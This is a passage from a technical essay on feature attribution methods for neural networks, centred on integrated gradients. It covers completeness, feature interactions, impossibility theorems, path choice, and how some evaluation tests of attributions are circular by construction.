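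They applied it to brain scans of eight people who looked at more than 70,000 different photographs over a year. A network received the activity at nearly 40,000 points of the visual cortex and predicted simple properties of the photograph. Its predictions correlated at 0.56 with the true contrast and at 0.59 with a measure of how fine detail fades relative to coarse structure. For contrast, the first visual area, V1, had a large positive total, while the next two, V2 and V3, had negative totals. For the other property, the scores were more even across areas, with more weight on later ones.

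Lelièvre and Chen suggest that V2 and V3 have negative totals because they correct an overestimate from V1, and don't think the model would do better without them. They did not test this by removing the areas, but a small example shows that such a correction is possible. Suppose a signal $s$ and a noise $n$ are independent and have equal variance. One sensor reads $1.5s + n$ and another reads $0.5s + n$. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers $s$ exactly, so its correlation with $s$ is 1, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. If we replace the second reading with its average, the correlation falls to 0.83.

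## The case that a correct total does not make the shares right

With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, integrated gradients attributes 1/2 to each feature for both $x_1x_2$ and $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. The product works like a logical "and", while the second function works like a logical "or", because either feature alone brings its output to 1. On the straight line from baseline to input, both features equal $\alpha$, so the second function's output is $2\alpha$ until $\alpha = 1/2$ and stays at 1 after that. Its slope with respect to each feature is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which averages to 1/2.

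The product and the "or" have the same attributions, which sum to 1. But removing one feature changes the product by 1 and leaves the "or" unchanged, so the attributions alone don't show whether a feature is indispensable or redundant.

| Function | Attributions | Total | Effect of removing either feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And": $x_1x_2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average: $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
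| "Or": $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The difference comes from interaction. Write $F_{10}$ for the output when only $x_1$ is on, $F_{01}$ when only $x_2$ is on, and so forth. The two ablation effects add up to

$$(F_{11}-F_{01}) + (F_{11}-F_{10}) = (F_{11}-F_{00}) + (F_{11}-F_{10}-F_{01}+F_{00}).$$

The first bracket on the right is the output difference. The second measures the interaction, which is 1 for the "and", −1 for the "or" and 0 for the average. Complete attributions must sum to the output difference alone, so no complete method can match both ablation effects unless the interaction is zero.

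Other complete methods do no better here. Any complete method that treats interchangeable features alike, such as the Shapley value, must give 1/2 to each. A path that moves $x_1$ first distinguishes the functions, giving $x_1$ and $x_2$ shares of 0 and 1 for the "and" and 1 and 0 for the "or". But in each case it gives everything to one of two features that play the same role.

Suppose an insurer charges 600 dollars, or 900 if a customer has late payments, high debt, or both. For a customer with both, each factor gets an attribution of 150 dollars, but paying off the debt alone would save nothing. If the surcharge applied only to customers with both, the attributions would be the same, but paying off the debt would save 300 dollars.

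### The impossibility theorems

Attributions can also mislead about small changes, even in models without interactions between features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how the output responds to a small change in one feature. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help, which is called algorithmic recourse. A hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis, which would make the watermark a spurious feature. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that used attributions this way, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival.

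The theorems rest on the following assumptions.

- The method is complete and satisfies a weak form of linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients qualifies, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value.
- The class of possible models is rich. It contains functions that follow any chosen curve near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent any function made of straight pieces.
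- The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. If the method averages over many baselines, some of them must lie outside it.

One feature is enough to see how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0, the input 1, and the neighbourhood the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. Compare the models

$$f_{\text{up}}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - x/4 & x \le 0.8 \\ x & x > 0.8 \end{cases} \qquad f_{\text{down}}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 + x/4 & x \le 0.8 \\ 2 - x & x > 0.8. \end{cases}$$

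Near the input, $f_{\text{up}}$ rises and $f_{\text{down}}$ falls. Both equal 1 at the baseline and at the input, so by completeness both have an attribution of 0. Changing the value at the baseline to $1 - \phi$ and redrawing the straight piece that leads to 0.8 gives any other attribution $\phi$. A model with more features can be built by adding one such function per feature, and weak linearity keeps their attributions separate. Any behaviour near the input can therefore occur with any attributions.

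Now take any rule that looks at the attributions and decides, perhaps with the help of a coin, whether the output rises or falls. It receives the same attributions for both models, so it answers "falls" with the same probability $p$. It is then right with probability $1-p$ on the rising model and $p$ on the falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues call the worst-case success rates over the two kinds of model specificity and sensitivity, and their main theorem is

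$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin that ignores the model reaches equality, and in this sense complete and linear methods do no better than random guessing.

This claim is about guarantees, so a rule could fail on the worst pair in the class and still be right on nearly every network that anyone trains. Bilodeau and colleagues also look at an average case, the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at the input $x=1$, with $n \ge 2$ and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution has the wrong sign for the local slope in at least a quarter of these models if the average of $X^n$ over the baselines $X$ is between 1/2 and 1.

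Their proof drops the average of $X$ itself, which amounts to assuming it is zero. With $n = 2$ and baselines split evenly between −0.9 and 0.9, the signs disagree for 31% of the models, as the proposition predicts. With a single baseline at 0.9, they disagree for less than 1%. When the baseline is close to the input, the attribution is a fairly good guide to the slope at the input.

### What the experiments found

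Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, such as credit approvals and the origins of wines, and on three sets of small images. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained each network's outputs on 20 examples. Average test accuracies ranged from 80% to 100%. To find the true answers, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 of these variants. For recourse, they recorded whether the average output was higher when the feature was above its present value than when it was below. For spurious features, they recorded whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of features.

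Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted these answers about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. The paper reports the results as curves of true positives against false positives at 40 thresholds. On some of the tabular tasks, the plain gradient and two other local methods did much better. On images, every method performed close to chance, including the plain gradient, which does not satisfy completeness. The image results therefore can't show that completeness caused the poor performance.

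The recourse test also put integrated gradients at a disadvantage that has little to do with the theorems. It took a high attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. With one of the two baselines, which set every feature to its average, this can be wrong even for a linear model. If the output is $x$, the baseline is 0 and $x$ is −1, the attribution is −1, although raising $x$ raises the output. Dividing the attribution by the feature's value minus its baseline value would correct the sign. The other baseline set every feature to its minimum, so this difference was never negative, which may partly explain why that baseline generally gave better results.

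### What the theorems leave open

The models in the proof are sums of separate functions, so each attribution in them equals the feature's ablation effect. Resetting $x$ from 1 to 0 changes the output of neither $f_{\text{up}}$ nor $f_{\text{down}}$, which matches the attribution of 0. The theorems therefore don't count against using attributions to predict the effect of resetting a feature to its baseline.

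For the same pair of models, it would also be impossible to infer the local slope from ablation effects, which are not complete in general. Bilodeau and colleagues blame both completeness and the distant baseline, but the distant baseline seems to be the main cause. The argument from the "and" and the "or" is separate because it depends entirely on interaction.

The theorems also concern only the attributions for a single input. In a one-feature model, the attributions at 1.1 and at 1 from the same baseline differ by exactly $f(1.1) - f(1)$, so a second attribution recovers the local change. But anyone who can compute that attribution can also get the change by running the model at both points and subtracting. The theorems do not cover simple models either. In a linear model, for example, dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline gives the slope everywhere.

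Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model many times. A single feature needs few runs, and their experiments used 20 to get the true answers. Many more are needed when many features move together. For a watermark of ten pixels, and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, they estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting an output change of more than 1% in response to a 5% change in the pixels. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

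### Objections to completeness as an aim

Some researchers don't want scores that sum to the output difference in the first place. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, distinguish attribution from *influence*, which is how sensitive the output is to a feature. They define the influence of feature $i$ as its slope averaged over a distribution $P$ of inputs that the user chooses:

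$$\chi_i = \int \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)\, P(x)\, dx .$$

If $P$ is uniform on the line from baseline to input, this is the average slope in the formula for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients then multiplies it by the feature's distance from the baseline, which makes the scores sum to the output difference. For $F = 3x_1$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 0.01, the influence of $x_1$ is 3 and its attribution is 0.03. Both numbers are correct, but a user who wants to know how strongly the model responds to $x_1$ needs the influence.

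Influence also has a uniqueness theorem, based on three axioms that don't involve a total. First, a feature's influence in a linear model is its coefficient. Second, if two functions have the same slope with respect to a feature wherever $P$ puts weight, the feature has the same influence in both. Third, the influence over a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of the separate influences. The proof starts with a distribution concentrated on one point and replaces $F$ with a linear function that has the same slope there. The first two axioms then make the influence equal to that slope, and the third extends the result to averages. Axioms alone therefore can't settle whether to require completeness, because there is a set of axioms with completeness and a set without it, and each leads to a different measure.

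Dhamdhere and colleagues, who proposed conductance, criticised influence measures for giving unintuitive results. Leino and colleagues replied that this criticism presupposes completeness, a position they found "difficult to get behind". They pointed out that completeness is not always required even in the theory of voting power, which is closely related to cost sharing. Philip Straffin had analysed two voting power indices, one complete and one not, and shown that the choice between them depends on whether the voters are independent.

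A majority vote among three people shows the difference. A voter decides the outcome when the other two disagree. If everyone votes yes or no by an independent fair coin, this happens half the time, so the three voters' scores sum to 3/2. Suppose instead that all three share the same probability $p$ of voting yes, and that $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of being decisive is then

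$$\int_0^1 2p(1-p)\,dp = \tfrac13 ,$$

and the scores sum to 1. These second scores are the Shapley values. The shared $p$ plays the same role as $\alpha$ on the straight line, where all features move together. If the features of a network vary independently in practice, it is less clear why one should average over that line.

Leino and colleagues also showed that influence scores can be useful without summing to the output difference. In VGG16, an image classifier, they ranked the 4,096 units of one layer by their average influence on a class, kept those with the strongest positive and negative influence, and switched off the rest. With less than a quarter of the units, the reduced network recognised 71% of the chainsaws, up from 14% for the full network, and made no false identifications. Ranking the units by how active they were gave 21%. Leino and colleagues chose the number of units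 that worked best and did not try a complete method on the same layer, so the result doesn't show that completeness would have hurt. They suspect that attribution and influence are both useful.

The sceptical commenter on Apollo Research's forum post gave a more specific reason, but said they had little confidence in it. They saw no reason to care about the slope at the baseline, thought that no sensible method achieves completeness, and doubted attribution in general. On the saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, integrated gradients gets its whole score from slopes in the half of the path nearest the baseline. Those slopes don't show how small changes to the input would affect the output, but they fully account for the output's rise from 0 to 1.

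### How the path moves the shares

Over any stretch of a path, the features' contributions sum to the change in output. If the output barely changes, the contributions nearly cancel, but each one can still be large. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that these flat stretches contribute disproportionately to the attributions of image classifiers. They proposed a variant that relies mainly on the steeper parts of the path. Leaving out a flat stretch hardly affects the total but can change the shares considerably.

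Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, saw the same thing in one photograph. The output was almost constant over the last 70% of the straight path, while the slopes with respect to the pixels remained high. They blame this for much of the noise in the attributions, meaning scores on pixels unrelated to the predicted object.

Their method, Guided IG, uses the model's slopes to choose its path. At each step it moves only the features with the smallest slopes, typically the lowest 10%, towards their input values. Features with steep slopes move last. Guided IG is still a path method, so its attributions are complete.

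Adding a small term to the product shows how much the shares can depend on the path. Let $F = x_1x_2 + 0.01x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients gives 0.50 to $x_1$ and 0.51 to $x_2$. Guided IG first moves the input with the smallest slope, which is $x_1$, because its slope is 0 as long as $x_2$ is 0, while the slope for $x_2$ is at least 0.01. The output stays at 0 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1, so $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets the full 1.01. Yet setting $x_1$ back to 0 would lower the output by 1.00, almost as much as setting $x_2$ back to 0.

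Kapishnikov and colleagues also offer a version that forces the path back to the straight line at anchor points. With 20 anchors, $x_1$ would get 0.48. The total is 1.01 in every version.

Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well high attributions matched the regions people had marked as the object, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one ImageNet classifier, integrated gradients scored 0.655 and Guided IG without anchors scored 0.712. For a network that detects eye disease in retinal scans, integrated gradients did better, scoring 0.833 against 0.619 for Guided IG without anchors. Adding 20 anchors raised Guided IG's score to 0.863. These scores measure whether attributions fall on the object, which is not necessarily what the network used. Still, a user who checked only the totals would not have known that Guided IG without anchors did so badly on the scans.

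Kapishnikov and colleagues also ran both methods around closed loops, from an image through two random points and back. The total must be zero, and they argue that each pixel's score should be zero too, since a loop and its reverse cancel. The mean squared error for integrated gradients was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of Guided IG, depending on the network. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guided IG follows paths with small slopes and so tends to produce small scores, and a method that gave every pixel zero would have no error on this test.

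### A stronger completeness condition

In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) tried to fix the shares by adding another axiom. They trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Its output was nearly flat except at the boundary, so points well inside the same crescent had nearly the same output. Integrated gradients nevertheless gave some of these points very different attributions, depending on how the straight line from the baseline crossed the boundary. For some points, one coordinate got a large positive score and the other a large negative one, though the sum was still correct.

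Their alternative, Geodesic integrated gradients, looks for the path $\gamma$ with the least total movement in the output, up and down:

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \left| \frac{d}{dt} F(\gamma(t)) \right| dt .$$

Such a path is called a geodesic, the general term for a shortest route in a curved space. Writing $A_i$ for the attribution of feature $i$, they add the requirement of *no-cancellation completeness*:

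$$\sum_i |A_i| = |F(x) - F(x')| .$$

Together with ordinary completeness, this condition means that no two attributions can have opposite signs. Salek and Enguehard compare it to a ledger without hidden offsetting transactions. They state a theorem that a path satisfies the condition if and only if it is a geodesic.

Even along a geodesic, the absolute values of the attributions do not always sum to the absolute output difference. Let $F = 2x_1 - x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The slopes are constant, so every path between these points gives 2 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. The absolute values sum to 3, while the output difference is 1. The straight line is a geodesic here because the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 along it, and no path can have less total change in output. The proof wrongly asserts that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient. In this example the gradient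 points along $(2,-1)$ everywhere, and a path in that direction from $(0,0)$ never reaches $(1,1)$. The two sums are equal if a path follows the gradient all the way to the input, but few inputs lie on such a path from a given baseline.

This condition is also probably undesirable. In $2x_1 - x_2$ the second feature lowers the output, and −1 is the natural way to report that. Under this condition, an insurer that gives a discount for a long credit history would have to hide the discount. The condition also does not determine how to divide an interaction. For the product $x_1x_2$, the shares (1/2, 1/2), (1/3, 2/3) and (0, 1) all satisfy it.

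The method may still be an improvement in practice. Salek and Enguehard explained a classifier's predictions for 100 photographs, masked the highest-scoring pixels, and measured the drop in the predicted probability. Their summary score, averaged over different amounts of masking, was 0.27 for Geodesic integrated gradients, 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.16 for a random ranking. They give no confidence intervals, and the geodesic method took about 14 minutes per picture instead of one second. For images, they also replaced the exact geodesic with a heuristic search, whose paths could end slightly away from the baseline and the input unless they added a penalty. The result gives some support for adapting the path to the model, but it hardly tests the theorem.

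### How far a stated baseline answers the objections

Defenders of integrated gradients can reply that an attribution answers a specific question, and that the baseline is part of that question. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people assign blame in the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. On this view, it is a mistake to fault an attribution computed from a black baseline for being wrong about small changes, because the effect of small changes is a different question.

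This is a good reply to the impossibility theorems. The attribution of 0 for $f_{\text{up}}$ correctly describes the move from 0 to 1, and a user who wanted the slope at 1 should have asked for that. But the reply requires the baseline to represent something the user cares about. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) stresses that each choice of baseline carries implicit assumptions, and relates the choice to the problem of what it means for a feature to be missing.

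Choosing a baseline is harder still inside a network. Apollo Research notes that even zero, the obvious candidate, can be inconsistent from one layer to the next. For instance, a sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so a baseline of zero in one layer does not produce zero in the next.

The reply works less well against the "and" and the "or". Both have the same baseline, input and attributions, yet removing one feature reduces the output of the "and" to zero and leaves the output of the "or" unchanged. The 1/2 is the part of the change in output that came through $x_1$ while both features rose together at the same rate, so its meaning depends on the path. It is legitimate to ask for that quantity, and integrated gradients computes it exactly. But a customer who hears that high debt accounts for 150 dollars of a premium will probably take it to mean that paying off the debt saves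 150 dollars. This matters less when dividing a telephone bill, since the departments need a rule they can accept and the shares don't have to predict anything.

A different baseline, $(0,1)$, where only $x_1$ is missing, does distinguish the two functions. No other feature changes between this baseline and the input, so the attribution of $x_1$ equals its ablation effect, which is 1 for the "and" and 0 for the "or". The defender can therefore answer the customer's question correctly, but running the model twice and subtracting the outputs would have given the same number without an integral.

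The remaining advantage of integrated gradients is that it needs less computation when there are many questions of this kind. In the discussion under Apollo Research's post, one participant compared the work needed to score every connection between two layers of $d$ features. Removing the connections one at a time takes $d^2$ runs, while integrated gradients takes about $d$ pairs of forward and backward passes for each step. With 1,000 features per layer and 20 steps, that is a million runs against 20,000 pairs of passes.

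## Which tests of attributions are true by construction

Integrated gradients takes less computation than removing features one at a time, but it is a useful substitute only if its attributions predict the effects of those removals. Researchers can check this by comparing the attributions with measured effects, but a test is circular if the definition of the attributions even partly guarantees a good result.

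Sarpong and Commey distinguish a theorem about a method from a hypothesis about a dataset or architecture. This helps to spot the extreme cases, where no network could fail the test. Passing such a test confirms a theorem about integrated gradients. A pass is evidence about a particular network only if some other network could have failed.

### Predicting a total from its parts

Suppose a researcher computes attributions for 1,000 inputs, adds them up for each input and plots the sums against the output differences. Completeness guarantees that all the points lie on the diagonal, apart from errors in the numerical integration, so the plot shows only whether the program used enough integration steps.

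Scores can satisfy completeness even if they carry no information about the features. Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft Local Completeness* that rescaling a flat map, which gives every pixel the same score, can make it satisfy completeness. If the output difference is 0.8 and the picture has 10,000 pixels, each pixel gets 0.00008.

A regression can hide the identity. Let $D$ be the output difference and $A_1, \dots, A_n$ the attributions of $n$ features, and fit

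$$D = b_0 + b_1A_1 + \dots + b_nA_n + \text{error}$$

over many inputs. With $b_0 = 0$ and all the other coefficients equal to 1, completeness makes the error zero on every input, and least squares can't improve on that. No other coefficients fit perfectly unless some attribution is a linear combination of the others and a constant. The researcher therefore finds coefficients of 1 and an $R^2$ of 1. Trying the regression on new inputs, the usual protection against overfitting, doesn't help, since the identity holds there too.

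If the researcher leaves some features out, $R^2$ falls below 1 and starts to look like an empirical result. Suppose the attributions vary independently across inputs, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Any $k$ of them account for $k\sigma^2$ of the total variance $n\sigma^2$, so $R^2 = k/n$. Three out of four attributions would "explain" 75% of the variance in the output difference.

With a single attribution, this becomes a correlation between a part and the total that contains it:

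$$\mathrm{corr}(A_1, D) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A_1,\, A_1 + \dots + A_n)}{\sigma \cdot \sigma\sqrt n} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

$A_1$ is independent of the other parts, so its only nonzero covariance is with itself. The correlation is 0.5 for four features and 0.1 for a hundred. In many fields 0.5 would count as a strong result, and with 1,000 inputs it would be highly significant.

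Real attributions are seldom independent or equally variable, so completeness only partly guarantees that each one correlates positively with their total, $D$. If four independent attributions have variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1, the first correlates with $D$ at 0.87 and each of the others at 0.29. An attribution that tends to offset the others can even correlate negatively with $D$. But the covariances of all the attributions with $D$ must add up to the variance of $D$, so their average is positive whatever the network has learned.

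Psychologists have the same problem when they correlate the answers to one question with the total score on a questionnaire. A common correction is to leave that question out of the total. The equivalent here is to correlate $A_1$ with $D - A_1$, which gives zero if the parts are independent. This removes the guarantee, but it only compares attributions with one another and measures nothing new about the network.

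Statisticians call a related mistake *circular analysis*, or "double dipping". Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe it as using the same data first to characterise the variables and then to draw inferences from them. In their example, researchers find that a manipulation did not change the average firing rate of a group of neurons, then split the neurons by their activity before the manipulation and find that the subgroups responded differently. This can happen even if the manipulation did nothing, because neurons that fired unusually little by chance tend to fire more the next time.

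Fresh data would expose that mistake, since the chance variation would not recur, but it would not expose the flaw in a regression on complete attributions. Rubinov (2023) describes a closer parallel in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, where researchers unintentionally present existing knowledge as a new discovery. He estimates that this problem affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over a decade. He proposes building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing whether a proposed discovery goes beyond it. For attributions, the known fact is that they sum to the output difference.

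### When attributions must equal ablation effects

Attributions must agree with ablation effects in two cases, even though measuring an ablation effect requires another run of the network.

When the input $x$ differs from the baseline $x'$ only in feature $i$, every other feature gets an attribution of zero, so by completeness feature $i$ gets the whole output difference $F(x) - F(x')$. Resetting feature $i$ to its baseline value turns $x$ into $x'$, so its ablation effect is also $F(x) - F(x')$. This happens when a researcher uses a baseline sentence that differs from the input in a single word and treats that word as one feature.

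In the other case, the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $F(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. The slope with respect to $x_i$ then depends on $x_i$ alone, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 f_i'\big(x'_i + \alpha(x_i - x'_i)\big)\,d\alpha = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i).$$

Resetting $x_i$ to $x'_i$ changes only the term $f_i$, so the ablation effect is also $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$.

The attribution and the ablation must use the same baseline for their numbers to match. If $f_i(x_i) = x_i$ and the input is 3, a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 3, while resetting the feature to an average of 2 changes the output by 1. But for any one feature in an additive model, the gap between the two numbers is the same on every input, so they still correlate perfectly across inputs.

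Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the linear case, in which slope times feature value agrees as well. That older method can fail in additive models with curves. For $F = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, integrated gradients and ablation both give 1 to each feature, while slope times value gives 2. (Their proof assumes that every non-linear model has interacting features, which this example disproves.)

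Agreement does say something about the model. With two features, both attributions can equal the ablation effects only if the interaction is zero, but with three or more, interactions can cancel. Let

$$F = 3x_1x_2x_3 - 2(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3),$$

with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones. Each attribution is −1 and so is each ablation effect, although the function consists entirely of interactions. Such coincidences should be rare over many inputs, so consistent agreement suggests that the model is nearly additive there. It does not show that integrated gradients handles interactions well, because there are few to handle.

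Ancona and colleagues found an example in a very shallow network they trained to classify film reviews, which was right 87.3% of the time. All the attribution methods they compared gave equivalent results on it, and the summed attributions of random groups of words correlated almost perfectly with the effect of removing those groups. They concluded that each word contributed nearly independently of its context.

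When features interact, attributions and ablation effects can disagree, as they do for the "and" and the "or". Comparing them is then a real test, but both still depend on the same model, example and baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel has an attribution and an ablation effect of exactly zero. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn that clusters like this can produce spurious correlations. Suppose half the pixels are black, and that the attributions and ablation effects of the rest are unrelated, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The correlation over all pixels is then 0.67. Dropping the features that equal their baseline values reduces it to zero.

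Researchers can also remove several features at once. Ancona and colleagues say a method satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if, for every group of $n$ features, the attributions sum to the effect of removing the whole group. Integrated gradients satisfies this by construction when $n$ is the total number of features, because the condition is then the same as completeness. Ablation satisfies it by construction when $n = 1$, because its scores are the effects of removing single features. Both methods can fail the condition for values of $n$ in between.

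To measure how badly they fail, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random groups of features of a given size for each input and correlated the summed attributions with the drops in output. Because every group has the same size $n$, adding a constant $c$ to every attribution adds $nc$ to every sum and leaves the correlation unchanged, so a correct total gives no advantage. If they had mixed groups of different sizes, even a map that gives every feature the same attribution would probably have correlated well with the drops, because larger groups have larger sums and usually cause larger drops.

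In all their experiments, the correlation for single ablation effects fell steadily as the groups of features grew. They recommend integrated gradients and similar methods for capturing the combined effect of many features. Methods can fail this test. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) applied it to two standard image classifiers, and every method scored in the lowest tenth of the scale when the features were single pixels. Scores rose to about 30% of the scale when the features were tiles of 8 by 8 pixels.

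### Tests that favour a particular method

A test can favour one method without involving the total. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, worked this out for a measure that they call infidelity. Change the input by a random amount $I$, use the scores to predict the change in output, and average the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i \phi_i I_i - \big(F(x) - F(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

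Here $\phi_i$ is a score per unit of change in feature $i$, and multiplying it by the feature's distance from the baseline gives an attribution. The best scores depend on which changes the tester chooses.

| Changes to the input | Scores with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| All features go to the baseline together | Those of any complete method |
| One feature at a time goes to zero | Ablation effects |
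| One feature at a time moves a tiny step | The gradient |
| Random groups go to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley values |

In the first row, a rescaled flat map has an infidelity of zero. Yeh and colleagues regard these results as a strength of the measure because it unifies existing methods and suggests new ones. But the results mean that one can't use infidelity to compare methods without justifying the choice of input changes.

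In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), Ju, Zhang and colleagues showed how much this choice can matter. They compared three methods on a language model that classifies film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in output. Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives from a language model. HEDGE replaces the rest of the sentence with padding. Higher values in the table are better.

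| What the test does to words | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces them with likely words | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pads the unimportant ones | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best when the test resembles its own procedure. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare methods quantitatively. That seems too strong, because leave-one-out is by definition the correct method for someone who wants to know the effect of deleting a word. But its high score on such a test isn't evidence that it explains the model better in general.

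Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, found a similar effect with artificial data. They inserted class labels into photographs as small watermarks in one dataset and as stripes in another, and designed one attribution method for each shape. Each method scored above 0.9 on the dataset it was designed for and 0.6 or less on the other.

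American lenders must give rejected applicants a notice of the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a matched test for this procedure. The test replaces random groups of factors with the approved applicant's values, and correlates the fall in the predicted risk score with the share of the notice's factors that are in the group. With suitable weights on the groups, this correlation ranks notices exactly as the Wells Fargo procedure does, so the notices that the procedure selects always score highest. Shanklin and colleagues built the test to expose the assumptions behind the procedure. A lender could not cite a high score as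 independent evidence that a notice is accurate, because the score only shows that the notice follows the procedure.

In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But an applicant who fixed only the credit history, or only the use of credit, would lower the score by the full 4, while fixing only delinquency would lower it by 3 and fixing only the inquiries by 2.5.

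Other tests would lead to different notices. Ranking factors by the effect of ablating each one alone selects the two interacting factors. If the test is how far the score falls when both named factors return to their approved values, the score falls by only 4 for this pair, compared with 5.5 for delinquency and inquiries and 7 for credit history and delinquency. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the test must be chosen according to the purpose of the notice, and that the law doesn't settle how to treat joint effects.

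### Shuffling the attributions

Rubinov's advice suggests a simple diagnostic for tests that depend on the total attribution. The diagnostic is to shuffle each input's attributions randomly among its features, rerun the test, and compare the average result over several shuffles with the original result. Shuffling keeps the sum of the attributions but destroys the link between each feature and its attribution. If the average is about the same as the original result, the test measures the total and not how it is divided among the features.

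| Test | Original result | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Summed attributions predict the output difference | Exact | Exact |
| Regression on all attributions | Coefficients of 1, perfect fit | The same |
| One of four attributions correlates with the total | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attributions correlate with ablation effects within one input, additive model | 1 | 0 on average |

The third row assumes independent attributions with equal means and variances. If the means are equal but the variances are 9, 1, 1 and 1, as before, shuffling gives 0.5 for every feature, compared with the original 0.87 for the first feature and 0.29 for the others. The differences show which attributions vary most, but they still don't involve any measured effect.

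The diagnostic is most useful for comparisons that pool many inputs. Suppose one input has two features with attributions of 3 and 1 and ablation effects of 1 and 3, and another has attributions of 13 and 11 and ablation effects of 11 and 13. The attributions rank the features in the wrong order for both inputs, but the correlation over all four pairs is 0.92. Shuffling the attributions within each input gives an average correlation of 0.96. The high correlation therefore comes from the second input having larger attributions and effects, and within each input the attributions rank the features worse than chance would. Computing the correlation separately for each input gives −1 for both.

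*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) proposed a similar check, which measures how often a test gives a better result for a real attribution method's scores than for random scores between 0 and 1. Six tests were compared on text classifiers, and the two that best distinguished real scores from random ones were removing the highest-scoring words and keeping only those words. Unlike shuffled attributions, the random scores don't preserve the total or the signs. But these two tests use only the ranking of the words, which is random in both cases, so the result also shows that they measure more than the total.

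Ranking tests have a different weakness because they can't confirm the sizes of the scores, which completeness is supposed to make meaningful. Li and colleagues note that scores of 1, 2 and 3 get the same result as scores of 1, 1.1 and 100, because the order of removal is the same.

Chan and colleagues' check is also partly circular. One of the tests correlates each word's score with the model's output after removing that word. One of the six attribution variants they compare uses the resulting drop in output as the word's score, so it gets a perfect correlation by construction. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the check to explanations in ordinary language, and uses edited models to obtain faithful and unfaithful explanations instead of random scores.

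Shuffling detects only circularity that comes through the total. The Shapley-based credit notices were guaranteed to win their original test, but they would do much worse after a shuffle. The zero scores of black pixels need separate treatment, such as shuffling only among pixels that differ from the baseline. Shuffling single pixels also turns a smooth map into noise, which might lower its test score for reasons unrelated to how the total is divided among pixels. Shuffling larger tiles, or shifting the whole map sideways with wrap-around, keeps the total and most of the smoothness.

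### Fitting attributions to masked inputs

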